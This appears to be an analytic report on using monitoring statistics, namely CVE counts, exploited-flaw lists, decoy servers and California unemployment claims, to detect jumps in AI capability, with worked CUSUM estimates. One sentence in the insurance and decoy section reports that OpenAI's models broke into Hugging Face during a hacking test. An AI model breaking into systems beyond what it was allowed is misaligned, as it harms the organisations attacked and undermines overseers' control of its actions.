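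New York's ratio of fever visits to other visits also helps when files are missing, because missing files lower both numbers together. According to Heffernan and colleagues, only 63% of hospitals reported in time on a day when an email system failed.

Nowcasting is unreliable when most reports have not yet arrived. The self-driving car incidents mentioned earlier had a mean reporting delay of 170 days. If delays follow an exponential distribution, 16% of the reports arrive within 30 days. An estimate of 50 incidents based on those reports has a standard error of about 16, so a 30% rise could not be distinguished from chance variation.

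### Warning signs before a transition

A more ambitious idea is to detect a change before it happens. According to the theory of critical slowing down, a system that drifts towards a tipping point recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. Suppose a fraction *ρ* of each deviation from the normal level remains in the next period, and each period adds random noise with variance *σ²*. The correlation between neighboring values is then *ρ*, and the variance is

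σ² / (1 − ρ²)

The variance grows fourfold as *ρ* rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Autocorrelation and variance should therefore both rise before the transition, whatever its cause.

For infectious diseases, the tipping point is *R* = 1, where each case infects one other person on average. Below it, a case from abroad leads to a chain of 1/(1 − *R*) cases on average, which is two at *R* = 0.5 and ten at *R* = 0.9. Small outbreaks therefore become larger and last longer as *R* rises toward 1, well before an epidemic is possible.

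Brett and Rohani (2020), in *Dynamical footprints enable detection of disease emergence*, trained an algorithm on thousands of simulated epidemics to combine eight such statistics, then applied it to real diseases. It raised an alarm for mumps in England around 2000, four years before the large outbreak of 2004–05. They also tested it on whooping cough in the US, which returned in 37 states (counting Washington, DC) but not in 12 others. From 1990 on, the algorithm flagged nearly all of the 37, but also 30% to 50% of the 12. Some of these false alarms probably reflect small outbreaks in communities where few people were vaccinated. The algorithm relied mostly on statistics that describe the shape and relative spread of the counts, so its success supports the two classic signs only indirectly.

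Much of the other evidence comes from looking back at systems known to have collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, show why this is misleading. They simulated an animal population under constant conditions, with no approaching tipping point. In 266 of 1,000 runs, the population died out by chance. Before those collapses, variance and autocorrelation rose more often than in the full set of runs. To cross the threshold by chance, a population must move far in one direction in a short time, and that movement looks like a warning sign. Someone who studied only the collapsed populations would conclude that the signs work.

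The whooping cough test largely avoids this mistake because it includes states where nothing happened, and those states revealed the false alarms. The mumps result comes from a single national outbreak that the researchers knew about. *Anticipating infectious disease re-emergence and elimination* (Tredennick, O'Dea and colleagues, 2022) still describes real-world evidence of critical slowing down in diseases as scarce.

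The theory fits AI poorly. It requires a system to approach a threshold slowly, but a model release is a sudden change from outside, so there is no reason to expect warning signs in the months before it. The theory is a better fit for fraud techniques that spread from one criminal to another.

### Systems running in 2025 and 2026

The best recent results come from a system that its developers ran in real time. *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* (Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which combined Google searches with official health data for all 50 US states, starting in August 2024. In the 2024–25 season it detected 98% of outbreak onsets, about five weeks ahead on average, and 97% of peaks, about two weeks ahead. More than 82% of its alarms were correct. Search data can evidently still be useful when official data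 are used to correct them.

But these were seasonal viruses, influenza and RSV, so the system had to predict when a wave would come, but rarely whether one would. An alarm for a rare event has to predict both.

Elsewhere, health departments mostly use the established methods. *Enhancing Infectious Disease Preparedness in Rome* reports that the region around Rome compared 15 syndromes with the revised Farrington baseline during the 2025 Catholic Jubilee. *Mixed-methods evaluation and enhancement of Peel Public Health’s heat-related illness* reports that Peel Public Health, in Canada, adopted C1, C2 and C3 for heat-related illness after previously having staff judge the graphs by eye.

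Even in the large US program, many emergency departments do not report consistently. For a study of cannabis-related vomiting, CDC could use only 3,636 of 5,190 departments because the others had not reported consistently from January 2023 to May 2026. The condition also got its own diagnosis code in October 2025, according to *Trends in Emergency Department Visits Involving Cannabis Hyperemesis Syndrome*, and a new code can raise the count even when the number of patients has not changed. Burkom, Elbert and colleagues (2008) warned in *Developments in the Roles, Features, and Evaluation of Alerting Algorithms* that such changes in coding and participation set off false alarms and can hide real events.

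### Tracking and reassurance

Defenders of syndromic surveillance reply that it shouldn't be judged by whether it detects outbreaks first. The developers of ESSENCE say that its successful users value it more for confirming doctors' suspicions, countering rumors and tracking known outbreaks than for its alarms, and that these users don't base a public health response on an alarm alone. Connecticut doesn't require doctors to report norovirus, so emergency-room data are the main source of information on stomach illness in the community. *Developing a syndromic surveillance tool to support the epidemiological investigation* describes a tool that British officials built after the investigation had begun, to follow a puzzling series of hepatitis cases in children.

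Users can also search the records for a specific danger. Maricopa County in Arizona set up a query for Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection that doctors there might not expect. In June 2018 the query, which used no statistical threshold, picked out one child's record. The health department called the hospital, which reversed a potentially fatal decision about the child's medication.

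The other benefit of syndromic surveillance is reassurance. During the anthrax attacks of 2001 and the Republican convention of 2004, New York could report no unusual citywide rise in emergency visits. This was valuable, but the 49 missed outbreaks show that it ruled out little, because an absence of alarms is evidence only against events large enough to trigger one.

This defense suggests a more modest use for AI-related data. After a company releases a much stronger model, an analyst knows the date and roughly which kinds of fraud or software flaws to watch, and can measure whether they increase. If they don't, that is reassuring only to the extent that a harmful jump would have shown up in those records.

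## Vulnerability and cyber-incident data

Software security offers the best test so far of whether an indirect signal can reveal a capability jump. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on a known date, some direct tests put the model months ahead of the trend, and a public catalogue lists newly disclosed flaws each day. The number of new entries per month tripled between April and November 2026. A CUSUM on the serious flaws could have raised an alarm six days before the announcement, but the alarm would have been largely due to two organizations having begun to catalogue more flaws.

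### From a flaw to a catalogue entry

The catalogue is called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and its entries are called CVEs. Several hundred organizations can issue CVE numbers. Some assign them only to flaws in their own products, while others, such as GitHub, also assign them to flaws in other people's software. Most entries have a severity score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are rated high, and scores of 9.0 or more are rated critical. Below, "serious" means high or critical.

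Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts vulnerabilities by publication date, which can be long after discovery. Willison (2026) reproduces the timeline of a flaw in the programming language PHP that the security firm Wiz found with the help of AI models on 19 August. Details became public in October, after a leak, so a monthly count by publication date would record the discovery two months late.

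### The surge of 2026

The first signs came in February, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was finding flaws in widely used software. Gamblin (2026) reports in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* that Anthropic's models found 22 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. A newer model found 271 old bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks software flaws and attacks on them, reports that Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. The Glasswing partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and started a similar program for trusted partners on 7 May.

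Epoch AI (2026) tracked serious CVEs published by 21 notable organizations, mostly large software and hardware makers and open-source projects such as Linux and Mozilla. Before the Mythos announcement, the most they had published together in a month was about 490. They published about 1,550 in June and about 2,500 in July.

### A CUSUM on the monthly counts

Epoch AI's table for the whole catalogue goes back to 2020, so anyone can try a detector on it. In 2024 and 2025, the catalogue gained an average of 1,549 serious CVEs a month, with a standard deviation of 297. The chart below uses *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 and starts from zero in January 2026. The second version replaces the flat average with a line, fitted to the same 24 months, that rises by 13 CVEs each month.

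| Month in 2026 | Serious CVEs | S, flat baseline | S, rising baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2,035 | 1.14 | 0.62 |
| February | 1,905 | 1.84 | 0.74 |
| March | 2,926 | 5.98 | 4.36 |
| April | 2,561 | 8.89 | 6.67 |

With the flat baseline, the sum passes 5 in March. March's data were complete on 1 April, so an analyst could have seen the alarm six days before Anthropic announced the model. With the rising baseline, the alarm comes on April's data, as it does in a chart of CVEs of all severities with a flat baseline. Both of these versions would have raised the alarm at the beginning of May, more than three weeks after the announcement.

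The CUSUM has little advantage over simpler methods here. March's count was 4.6 standard deviations above the flat baseline, so a Shewhart chart would also have raised an alarm that month. By July the count was 13 standard deviations above the baseline, and the increase would have been obvious on a graph.

In theory, these settings produce one false alarm in about 78 years, but the catalogue has been much less stable than the theory assumes. The same chart, trained only on 2023 data (average 863 serious CVEs, standard deviation 142), raises an alarm in March 2024, after three months. The Linux kernel project gained the right to issue CVE numbers in February 2024 and went on to assign them to thousands of bug fixes that previously would not have received one.

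A change in scoring contributed to that alarm. In December 2023, 802 new entries had no severity score, compared with only six in January 2024. If the unscored flaws of 2023 were as severe as the scored ones, the true average for that year was about 1,080 serious CVEs a month, and about two-fifths of the apparent excess in March 2024 disappears. Scoring cannot fully explain the alarm, because a chart of all CVEs, scored or not, also raises an alarm in March 2024 when trained on 2023.

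When retrained on 2024 data, the chart raises no alarm in 2025, begins to climb that December and passes the threshold in March 2026. The estimated start of the change is therefore December 2025, four months before the announcement of Mythos Preview and two months before Claude Opus 4.6's work on Firefox.

### What caused the March alarm

Gamblin's analysis of January to April 2026 gives an explanation that fits the early date. In late 2025, some of the organizations that issue CVE numbers began expanding their operations. GitHub went from 785 CVEs in the first four months of 2025 to 4,313 in the same months of 2026, partly by giving numbers to older flaws that it had listed only in its own database. VulnCheck, which numbers flaws that nobody else has claimed, went from 26 to 837. Together they added 4,339 CVEs, almost exactly the net growth of the whole catalogue, because changes elsewhere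 roughly canceled out. Publishing in batches also affected the counts. The security company Patchstack published more than 500 flaws in add-ons for the website software WordPress on just two days in March.

A scan statistic would have flagged GitHub immediately. If GitHub had kept its 2025 share of all CVEs, it would have issued about 1,000 in those four months. It issued 4,313, which gives a score of about 3,300 by Kulldorff's formula. Google's Chrome scores about 150 and Mozilla about 30. CVEs arrive in batches, so the usual significance levels don't apply, but the ranking still separates GitHub's very large increase, which came mainly from cataloguing, from the much smaller increases in the two browsers. AI searches are known to have contributed to Mozilla's increase.

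Gamblin also estimates that AI discovered less than 1% of the total flaws. That figure is probably too low because it relies on published credits, and programmers who find a flaw with an AI tool are not required to say so. By mid-April, VulnCheck had found 75 CVEs that mentioned Anthropic, of which 40 credited its researchers and one explicitly credited Glasswing. CVE counts can also be lower than bug counts. Mozilla published 176 CVEs from January to April but fixed 271 bugs in a single version of Firefox, so many of those bugs evidently had no CVE number of their own.

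Epoch AI notes that Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview to find bugs before 7 April, which may have added some reports in March. Even so, AI is unlikely to account for much of the March excess of nearly 1,400 serious flaws. An analyst who looked only at the dates would have counted the alarm as a success because it came a few days before the news, although most of the increase probably had another cause.

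### Two versions of a forecast

The size of the early excess also depends on which forecast is used for comparison. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes a yearly forecast. SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026) gives the February version's median as 59,427 CVEs for 2026, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. Gamblin, who co-wrote the forecast, instead compares the actual counts with 43,757, which he attributes to the same February publication. He does not explain the difference.

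The CVE count for the first four months was 46% above forecast when measured against the lower figure. The 46% figure was widely repeated, including in APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), which summarizes FIRST's June update. In Gamblin's monthly figures, 32% of the year's CVEs fall in January to April. On that pattern, the published median implies about 18,800 CVEs by the end of April. The actual count was 20,293, only 8% higher.

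The interval matters more than the median for early warning. Its upper limit is almost four times its lower limit, so an alarm set at the upper limit would not have gone off at any point up to the autumn. FIRST had good reason to make the interval wide. Its 2025 forecast missed the yearly total by only 7.5%, but a method that closely follows past publication patterns is likely to fail when those patterns change.

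### From May to November

Gamblin refitted the forecast at the end of April with the expanded cataloguing included, and projected 65,632 CVEs for the year. FIRST's June update rounded this to 66,000. The monthly projections were far too low:

| Month in 2026 | Projected in May | Published | Serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 5,326 | 6,824 | 3,247 |
| June | 5,498 | 7,815 | 4,125 |
| July | 5,761 | 9,756 | 5,421 |
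| August | 5,499 | 12,252 | 7,045 |
| September | 5,736 | 14,922 | 7,748 |
| October | 5,784 | 17,001 | 8,492 |
| November | 5,593 | 17,223 | 7,995 |

The total from January to November was 106,057. If December matched November, the year's total would be about 123,000, above the upper limit of FIRST's February interval.

Cataloguing can't explain most of this rise. Epoch AI's group of 21 organizations leaves out VulnCheck and includes GitHub only for flaws in its own products, so it excludes the two main causes of the early excess. From June to July, serious CVEs rose by about 1,300 in the whole catalogue, and the 21 organizations accounted for about 950 of them. The rise is also concentrated in a few companies. Google's researchers name Oracle and Totolink, a maker of router software, and The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reports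 that Oracle patched 1,449 flaws.

Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, quotes VulnCheck's Josh Bressers, who says that AI-assisted searching drives most of the increase. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 CVEs by 9 November, or about 0.5% of the year's total. If Bressers is right, the surge comes mostly from many other researchers and companies that search code with AI tools. Nobody has published a count that supports his expert judgment, but AI-assisted searching fits the timing and breadth of the rise much better than cataloguing does.

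So the data probably do reflect a real increase in deployed capability, but they showed it late. June was the first month for which the cleaner series was three times its old record, and nobody could have known June's total before 1 July. Anthropic had announced the model almost three months earlier, and Epoch AI had published its assessment, based on direct tests, on 11 June.

The series is also poor at distinguishing a sudden jump in capability from gradual improvement. Mythos Preview was a sudden jump, but serious CVEs rose by about 29% a month from April to August. During that period, other developers released capable models, more people learned to use them, and reports had to pass through several stages before publication. Steady, small improvements could have produced a similar curve.

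### Thousands of findings in a queue

Anthropic's own records show how much of a signal can get stuck between discovery and publication. On its disclosure page, Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for its models' work on open-source software up to 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
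| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |
| CVE numbers issued | 230 |

More than 3,000 of the reported findings went directly to maintainers without outside review. Only one candidate in 165 had a CVE number, partly because maintainers can publish their own advisory or fix a flaw without announcing it. VulnCheck uses a different method to attribute CVEs to Anthropic and gets a different count, 442.

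Anthropic says that human review limits how fast it can clear its queue of candidate vulnerabilities, which was already long six months earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* reports more than 10,000 candidates rated high or critical after the first month, of which 97 had been fixed. By 22 May, the company had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects (Coopersmith 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). VulnCheck estimated that clearing the queue would take about 2.4 years at the pace then. Since then, Anthropic's models have found new candidates faster than the company has reported flaws. At its reporting rate of about 21 a day, clearing the remaining 33,000 or so would take more than four years, although review would probably eliminate many of them.

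When reviewers are working at full capacity, the number of CVEs published depends mostly on how many reports they can process. A model that finds twice as many flaws makes the queue longer but barely affects that number, while hiring more reviewers raises it even if the models stay the same. The problem extends well beyond Anthropic. At a July meeting, people who assign CVEs or check reports described sharply higher workloads, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026). The heavier workloads may be one reason the number of serious CVEs fell slightly in November, the first monthly fall since April.

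The number of candidates would be a faster but less reliable signal. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same findings. Garrity also reports that when Mythos Preview examined curl, a widely used data-transfer program, it produced five findings, of which three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug and one was a confirmed flaw. Anthropic's current figure of 94% confirmed findings is much more favorable, but it counts as real both duplicates of known flaws and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix.

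The dates in Anthropic's public ledger are another problem. When Garrity examined the ledger, about five months after Glasswing began, Anthropic had updated it only twice, each time in bulk. A plot of the entries by the date they appeared would have shown two sudden jumps caused only by the timing of the updates.

### Revised figures and changing rules

The figures above come from a table dated 5 December, which an analyst in the spring would not have had. This makes almost no difference to the total number of CVEs. Gamblin's counts for the first four months, taken at the end of April, are each within 0.2% of Epoch AI's current counts.

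Severity ratings change more. Epoch AI (2026) first described June's serious CVEs at the 21 organizations as more than 3.5 times the old record. It later revised that record from about 440 to about 490, because people had scored or amended older entries, and the ratio fell to a little over three. An 11% revision doesn't matter when the count has tripled, but 11% of the whole catalogue's March count is more than 300 CVEs, or one standard deviation. If that many ratings had still been missing on 1 April, the sum would have been just under the threshold of 5.

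Counts of serious flaws also depend on whose severity ratings are used. Epoch AI uses the rating from the organization that issued the CVE number and fills gaps with ratings from authorized third parties. Many users have relied on the US standards agency NIST, which adds scores in its own database. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* (2026) reports that NIST narrowed this work on 15 April, so most CVEs published after 1 March will not get a NIST score. A chart based on NIST's scores could therefore have shown a fall in serious flaws during their steepest rise on record.

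Reporting rules can change too. Since 26 October, the curl project has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, where more people can help with them. Cornelißen reports that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, made the change because of a wave of reports in which AI tools played a large part. The change probably shortens the delay before such flaws become public, so the count could rise for a while even if people are finding flaws at the same rate.

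### Better models or more searching?

Even if AI tools caused most of the surge, it doesn't follow that the models improved in proportion. Like a count of AI incidents, the number of CVEs mixes three factors:

published CVEs = search effort × flaws found per unit of effort × share published

Only the second factor reflects what the models can do. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem and thinks greater interest in finding bugs may have caused part of the increase.

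The best test of a capability gain would run an old and a new model on the same code with the same budget. The closest public example is from Mozilla, where Anthropic's models found 22 flaws in one version of Firefox and 271 two versions later. But Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that Mozilla's engineers had also built a new system around the models, on top of their existing automated testing. The number of searches per flaw is also not public, so the twelvefold increase cannot be used to estimate the gain in capability.

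Spending on vulnerability searches is partly a result of capability, though, because companies pay for more searches when each one is more likely to find something. Some of the extra spending can therefore help an analyst detect a jump in capability, but not estimate its size. Announcements also affect spending on their own, since a company that hears a rival's model can break into its products may start searching whether or not the claim is true.

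Many of the flaws are old, and nobody knows how many such flaws remain to be found. Searchers find the easiest ones first, so a one-off improvement in tools could cause a temporary rise in CVEs, followed by a fall as fewer old flaws remain. The number of CVEs could therefore drop while capability continued to improve.

### Are attackers exploiting more flaws?

CVE counts mostly reflect the work of people who report flaws so that others can fix them, but detecting misuse requires evidence of attacks. VulnCheck keeps a list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers have demonstrably used. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the list gained 495 entries in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. If attacks on different flaws were independent, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 31 between two such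 counts, so the actual difference of about 45 is not clear evidence of a rise. The number of CVEs grew by 45% over the same period.

The number of flaws attacked within 31 days of publication also stayed level, at about 200, much as in 2024 and 2025. In its June update, FIRST also found that the number of flaws most urgent to fix had hardly increased. In May, Gamblin estimated that fewer than 1% of the new entries from GitHub and VulnCheck were on the US government's list of exploited flaws or had an estimated chance of exploitation above 10%.

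Later figures are less reassuring. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026). At the 2025 rate, there would have been about 85 in eight months. The excess is about four times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. VulnCheck's list had 1,363 entries for 2026 by mid-November, according to Cornelißen. If that total is comparable with the 495 for the first half of the year, the monthly average rose from about 83 in the first half to about 190 since the start of July.

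It is unclear how much of this rise is due to AI. Google's researchers attribute it mainly to attackers quickly turning published flaws into working attacks, and less to new flaws known only to attackers. They think attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a fix, which shows where the flaw was. In one case of rapid exploitation, an AI agent from a third party, Hacktron AI, had autonomously found a flaw in software from the security company BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups followed within the week. Such discoveries by defenders give attackers more material, so exploitation could rise with the number of CVEs even if attackers had gained no new ability.

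Counts of exploited flaws also share some weaknesses with the CVE count. Garrity links a large increase that began in 2024 to companies starting to number flaws in WordPress add-ons. The totals also vary widely with the definition. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 884 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in 2025. For the same year, the security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws, up from 71 the year before, and Google counted 127. Rapid7's number doubled well before Mythos Preview existed, so a detector on that series might have raised an alarm in 2025.

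The evidence on the speed of attacks is mixed. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%, roughly its 2024 level. The median can also fall without attackers getting faster, because if the catalogue suddenly contains many more recent flaws, a larger share of the flaws that attackers use will be recent.

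Garrity also compared flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery with flaws overall. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 AI-credited flaws, or 1.3%, compared with 1.4% of all flaws. With only 14 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.2%, so the true rate for AI-credited flaws could be anywhere from half to about one and a half times the overall rate. The comparison also covers only disclosed flaws, and attackers who find a flaw with AI have good reason to keep it secret.

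### Ransomware, insurance and decoy servers

Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026) reports Verizon's finding that exploited flaws were the most common way into computer systems but accounted for only 31% of data breaches. AI could also make the other routes easier, for example by writing convincing messages that trick employees into revealing their passwords. An analyst would have to count attacks by their results, rather than by the flaws exploited, to detect such an effect.

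One such count comes from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many gangs publish the names of victims who refuse to pay, and researchers count them. This count rises when more victims refuse, even if the number of attacks stays the same, and it can fall when police shut down a gang. It also rarely shows whether the attackers used AI. AI developers' reports of banned accounts do show AI use, but they cover only the accounts that the developer caught.

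Insurers can divide claims by the number of policies, so growth in customers doesn't look like growth in attacks. However, claims arrive with a delay, and insurers respond to losses by raising prices or demanding better security, which changes the claim rate. A single severe event can also disappear in any of these totals. For example, no monthly count would have shown that OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking skills.

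Decoy servers are probably the most promising source. VulnCheck runs real, deliberately vulnerable machines on the internet and records attacks on them with almost no reporting delay. The operator can keep the number of machines and their software constant, which removes the two largest problems with the CVE data, which are changes in search effort and cataloguing. In the first half of 2026, these machines recorded attacks that used 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws, and only 12 of the 61 were on the US government's list.

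The series is small, at about ten exploited flaws a month. If the count varied only by chance, a lasting rise of 50% would be about 1.6 standard deviations, and a CUSUM with *h* = 5 would take about five months to detect it. Counting every attack instead would give much larger numbers, but also sharp bursts, because one attacker can try thousands of machines in a day. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings*, tried two standard forecasting methods on vulnerability sightings, which are also bursty, and then proposed alternatives. Decoys also miss attacks on individually chosen targets, where a scarce new capability would be most valuable.

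## Labor market data

A new AI model can affect the vulnerability catalogue within weeks, but it cannot affect labor statistics until employers adopt it and then cut jobs or hire fewer people. California nevertheless runs an early warning system based on unemployment claims. It has found no statewide surge so far. Its public figures suggest that it could detect a lasting rise of about 5% in claims from the most AI-exposed jobs after six months. Such a rise would not show whether or when AI systems had become more capable.

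### Scoring an occupation for AI exposure

An unemployment claim lists the person's last occupation, but not whether AI replaced them. Analysts therefore score each occupation for AI exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could do or already does. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) describes the two scores that California uses.

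The score for potential exposure comes from a 2024 study by OpenAI and academic researchers, which covered 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by their importance:

exposure = Σ (importance × task score) / Σ importance

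In a made-up example, a casino cashier has three equally important tasks. Recording sales scores 1, executing sales scores 0.5 and logging phone calls scores 0, so the occupation scores their average, 0.5.

Observed exposure measures how often people use Anthropic's Claude for an occupation's tasks. The calculation divides each task's share of Claude conversations equally among the occupations that include the task, then adds up the results for each occupation. Suppose 60% of conversations concern recording sales, 30% executing sales and 10% logging calls. If cashiers do all three tasks and online merchants do only the first two, cashiers get 30% + 15% + 10% = 55%.

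The two scores have a correlation of only 0.55. Mathematicians have the highest potential exposure, at 100%, but account for 0.36% of Claude use. Computer programmers have a potential exposure of 95% and account for 6.16% of use. Observed exposure depends on who Anthropic's customers are, and it measures an occupation's share of AI use, not the share of its work that AI does. Anthropic has since developed a measure of the share of work AI does, which gives full weight to automated use and half weight to use that assists a person. By this measure, Claude covers 67% of the work of data entry keyers, who account for 0.02% of use by the older measure.

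California's claims also use broader occupation codes than the scores do. One code, for computing and account-recording occupations, combines bookkeepers and tax preparers with stock clerks and sports referees. Its average score is 0.533, above California's threshold of 0.49 for high exposure. A stock clerk who files under this code therefore counts as highly exposed, although stock clerks score only 0.182.

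It isn't clear how well such scores predict job loss. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, tested earlier exposure scores on unemployment claims from 2010 to 2020 and found that individual scores predicted unemployment poorly. The scores also describe past AI systems, which makes them less useful for early warning. If a capability jump made AI good at tasks that currently score 0, the resulting layoffs would appear in the group labeled low-exposure.

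### California's early warning system

California launched its AI-Unemployment Tracker on 25 June 2026. *California becomes the first state to launch a tool* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2026) presents it as an early warning system for job losses. The California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, developed the tracker with the state agency that pays unemployment benefits.

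The tracker counts initial claims, which people file when they lose a job or when they reopen an earlier claim after working for a while. Applicants choose their last occupation from a list, and nobody verifies the choice. Occupations with exposure scores in the top quarter count as high exposure, including software developers and customer service representatives. Truck drivers and nursing assistants are in the bottom quarter.

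According to the California Employment Development Department's *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), monthly figures usually come out about two weeks after the month ends; October's came out on 12 November. Late and amended claims can still change the published counts.

California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026) gives its main results as three-month averages. For high potential exposure, the average was 52,800 claims a month in July, 52,200 in August, 49,900 in September and 49,800 in October. The September figure was not seasonally adjusted. The adjusted figure was 50,500, so the average fell by about 700 in October. Seasonal adjustment can change the direction of the result. The September update described a modest increase in adjusted claims, but the unadjusted averages it listed had fallen by 4.4%.

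A three-month average can also change because of the month that drops out of it. Each month, it changes by one third of the difference between the newest month's count and the count three months earlier. October's adjusted count was therefore about 2,100 below July's. The update does not include a direct comparison with September's.

California Policy Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions about the California AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026) calls the tracker an early warning system, but the tracker has no stated alarm threshold. Every monthly update so far has described the change as within the range of recent fluctuations, without giving that range. Without a threshold, nobody can work out how often the system would raise false alarms or check afterwards whether it missed something.

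### Graduates and the Bay Area

Hyman and colleagues found no evidence of a statewide surge in AI-related layoffs through May 2026. High-exposure occupations accounted for 30.3% of claims in 2023–2025, up from 27.8% in 2017–2019, but California Policy Lab does not consider the increase statistically significant.

Some groups did worse. Among people with a bachelor's degree, high-exposure claims rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to more than 22,000 in July 2023. They were still at about 16,000 in May 2026. In the San Francisco Bay Area, high-exposure claims rose by more than 50% and also stayed high. Comparing November with July overstates the increase, because claims are seasonal and had also peaked in July 2022. But seasonality does not explain why they remained high for three years.

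AI is one possible explanation, but technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, while interest rates were rising. Hyman and colleagues attribute the initial increase mainly to the aftermath of the pandemic and find its persistence into 2026 harder to explain that way. In the Bay Area, however, the average AI exposure of people filing claims began to rise several months before ChatGPT's release.

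A detector run on graduates' unemployment claims would probably have raised an alarm in the first half of 2023, close to GPT-4's release in March. The alarm could have looked like a success, as the vulnerability alarm of March 2026 did.

### Six layoffs that employers attributed to AI

To test the tracker, Hyman and colleagues chose six large employers that had publicly announced AI-driven mass layoffs and carried them out between March 2024 and April 2025. They took the planned layoff dates from the notices employers must file in advance. Before those dates, workers at the six companies filed about 100 claims a week in total. Claims rose sharply in the week of the layoffs and stayed high afterwards, mostly among workers in high-exposure jobs. After adjusting for normal turnover, about 58% of the affected workers filed within ten weeks.

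This is useful evidence that workers in AI-exposed jobs claim unemployment benefits when they lose those jobs, which was not obvious for well-paid professionals. It is a weak test of early warning, though, because the researchers already knew which employers to look at and when. A few hundred extra claims in a week would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in the statewide total.

The test also relies on employers' own explanations. Critics use the term "AI washing" for companies that blame AI for layoffs with other causes, such as earlier overhiring. Amazon did not blame AI when it announced 16,000 job cuts while expanding its AI work, but said the purpose was to reduce bureaucracy (Fortune, 2026). Outsiders cannot easily tell how much AI contributed to such layoffs.

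### The smallest rise a CUSUM could find

The public figures allow a rough estimate of the tracker's sensitivity. The most important unknown is how much monthly claims vary when nothing has changed. If each month varies independently with a standard deviation of *σ*, the typical change in a three-month average is

σ · √2 / 3 ≈ 0.47σ

The published changes for July, August and October were between 500 and 700 claims, which implies a *σ* of about 1,300. Including September's unadjusted fall of 2,300 raises the estimate to about 2,700. Four changes are too few for a reliable estimate, so the table uses an assumed *σ* of 2,500 (5% of a baseline of 50,000 claims) and also shows half and double that value.

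A one-sided CUSUM on seasonally adjusted monthly counts, with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 3, gives about one false alarm every ten years. On average, it detects a rise of 1.8 standard deviations after three months, a rise of 1.05 after six months and a rise of 0.65 after twelve months. Publication adds about two weeks to these delays.

| Assumed monthly variation | Found in 3 months | Found in 6 months | Found in 12 months |
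|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (1,250 claims) | 2,300 more claims a month | 1,300 | 800 |
| 5% (2,500 claims) | 4,500 | 2,600 | 1,600 |
| 10% (5,000 claims) | 9,000 | 5,300 | 3,300 |

With 5% variation, the smallest rise the chart would detect within six months is therefore 2,600 claims a month. If 58% of laid-off workers file, that is about 4,500 layoffs a month, or 27,000 by the time the alarm sounds. The true number would probably be higher, because the 58% comes from large, well-publicized layoffs. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) cites federal data showing that most unemployed people in 2022 did not apply for benefits.

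Running the same chart on three-month averages would delay the alarm, because the average shows only a third of a sudden rise in the first month, two thirds in the second and all of it in the third. For a noise-free rise of 1.8 standard deviations, the CUSUM on monthly counts reaches 1.3, 2.6 and 3.9 in successive months, passing the threshold of 3 in month three. On averages it reaches 0.1, 0.8, 2.1 and 3.4, passing in month four. For a rise of 1.05 standard deviations, the alarm moves from month six to month eight.

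A lower threshold could recover some of that time, because averages vary less than monthly counts. But neighboring averages share two of their three months, which makes them autocorrelated and would add false alarms. The averages are fine for a graph, but a detector should use the monthly counts.

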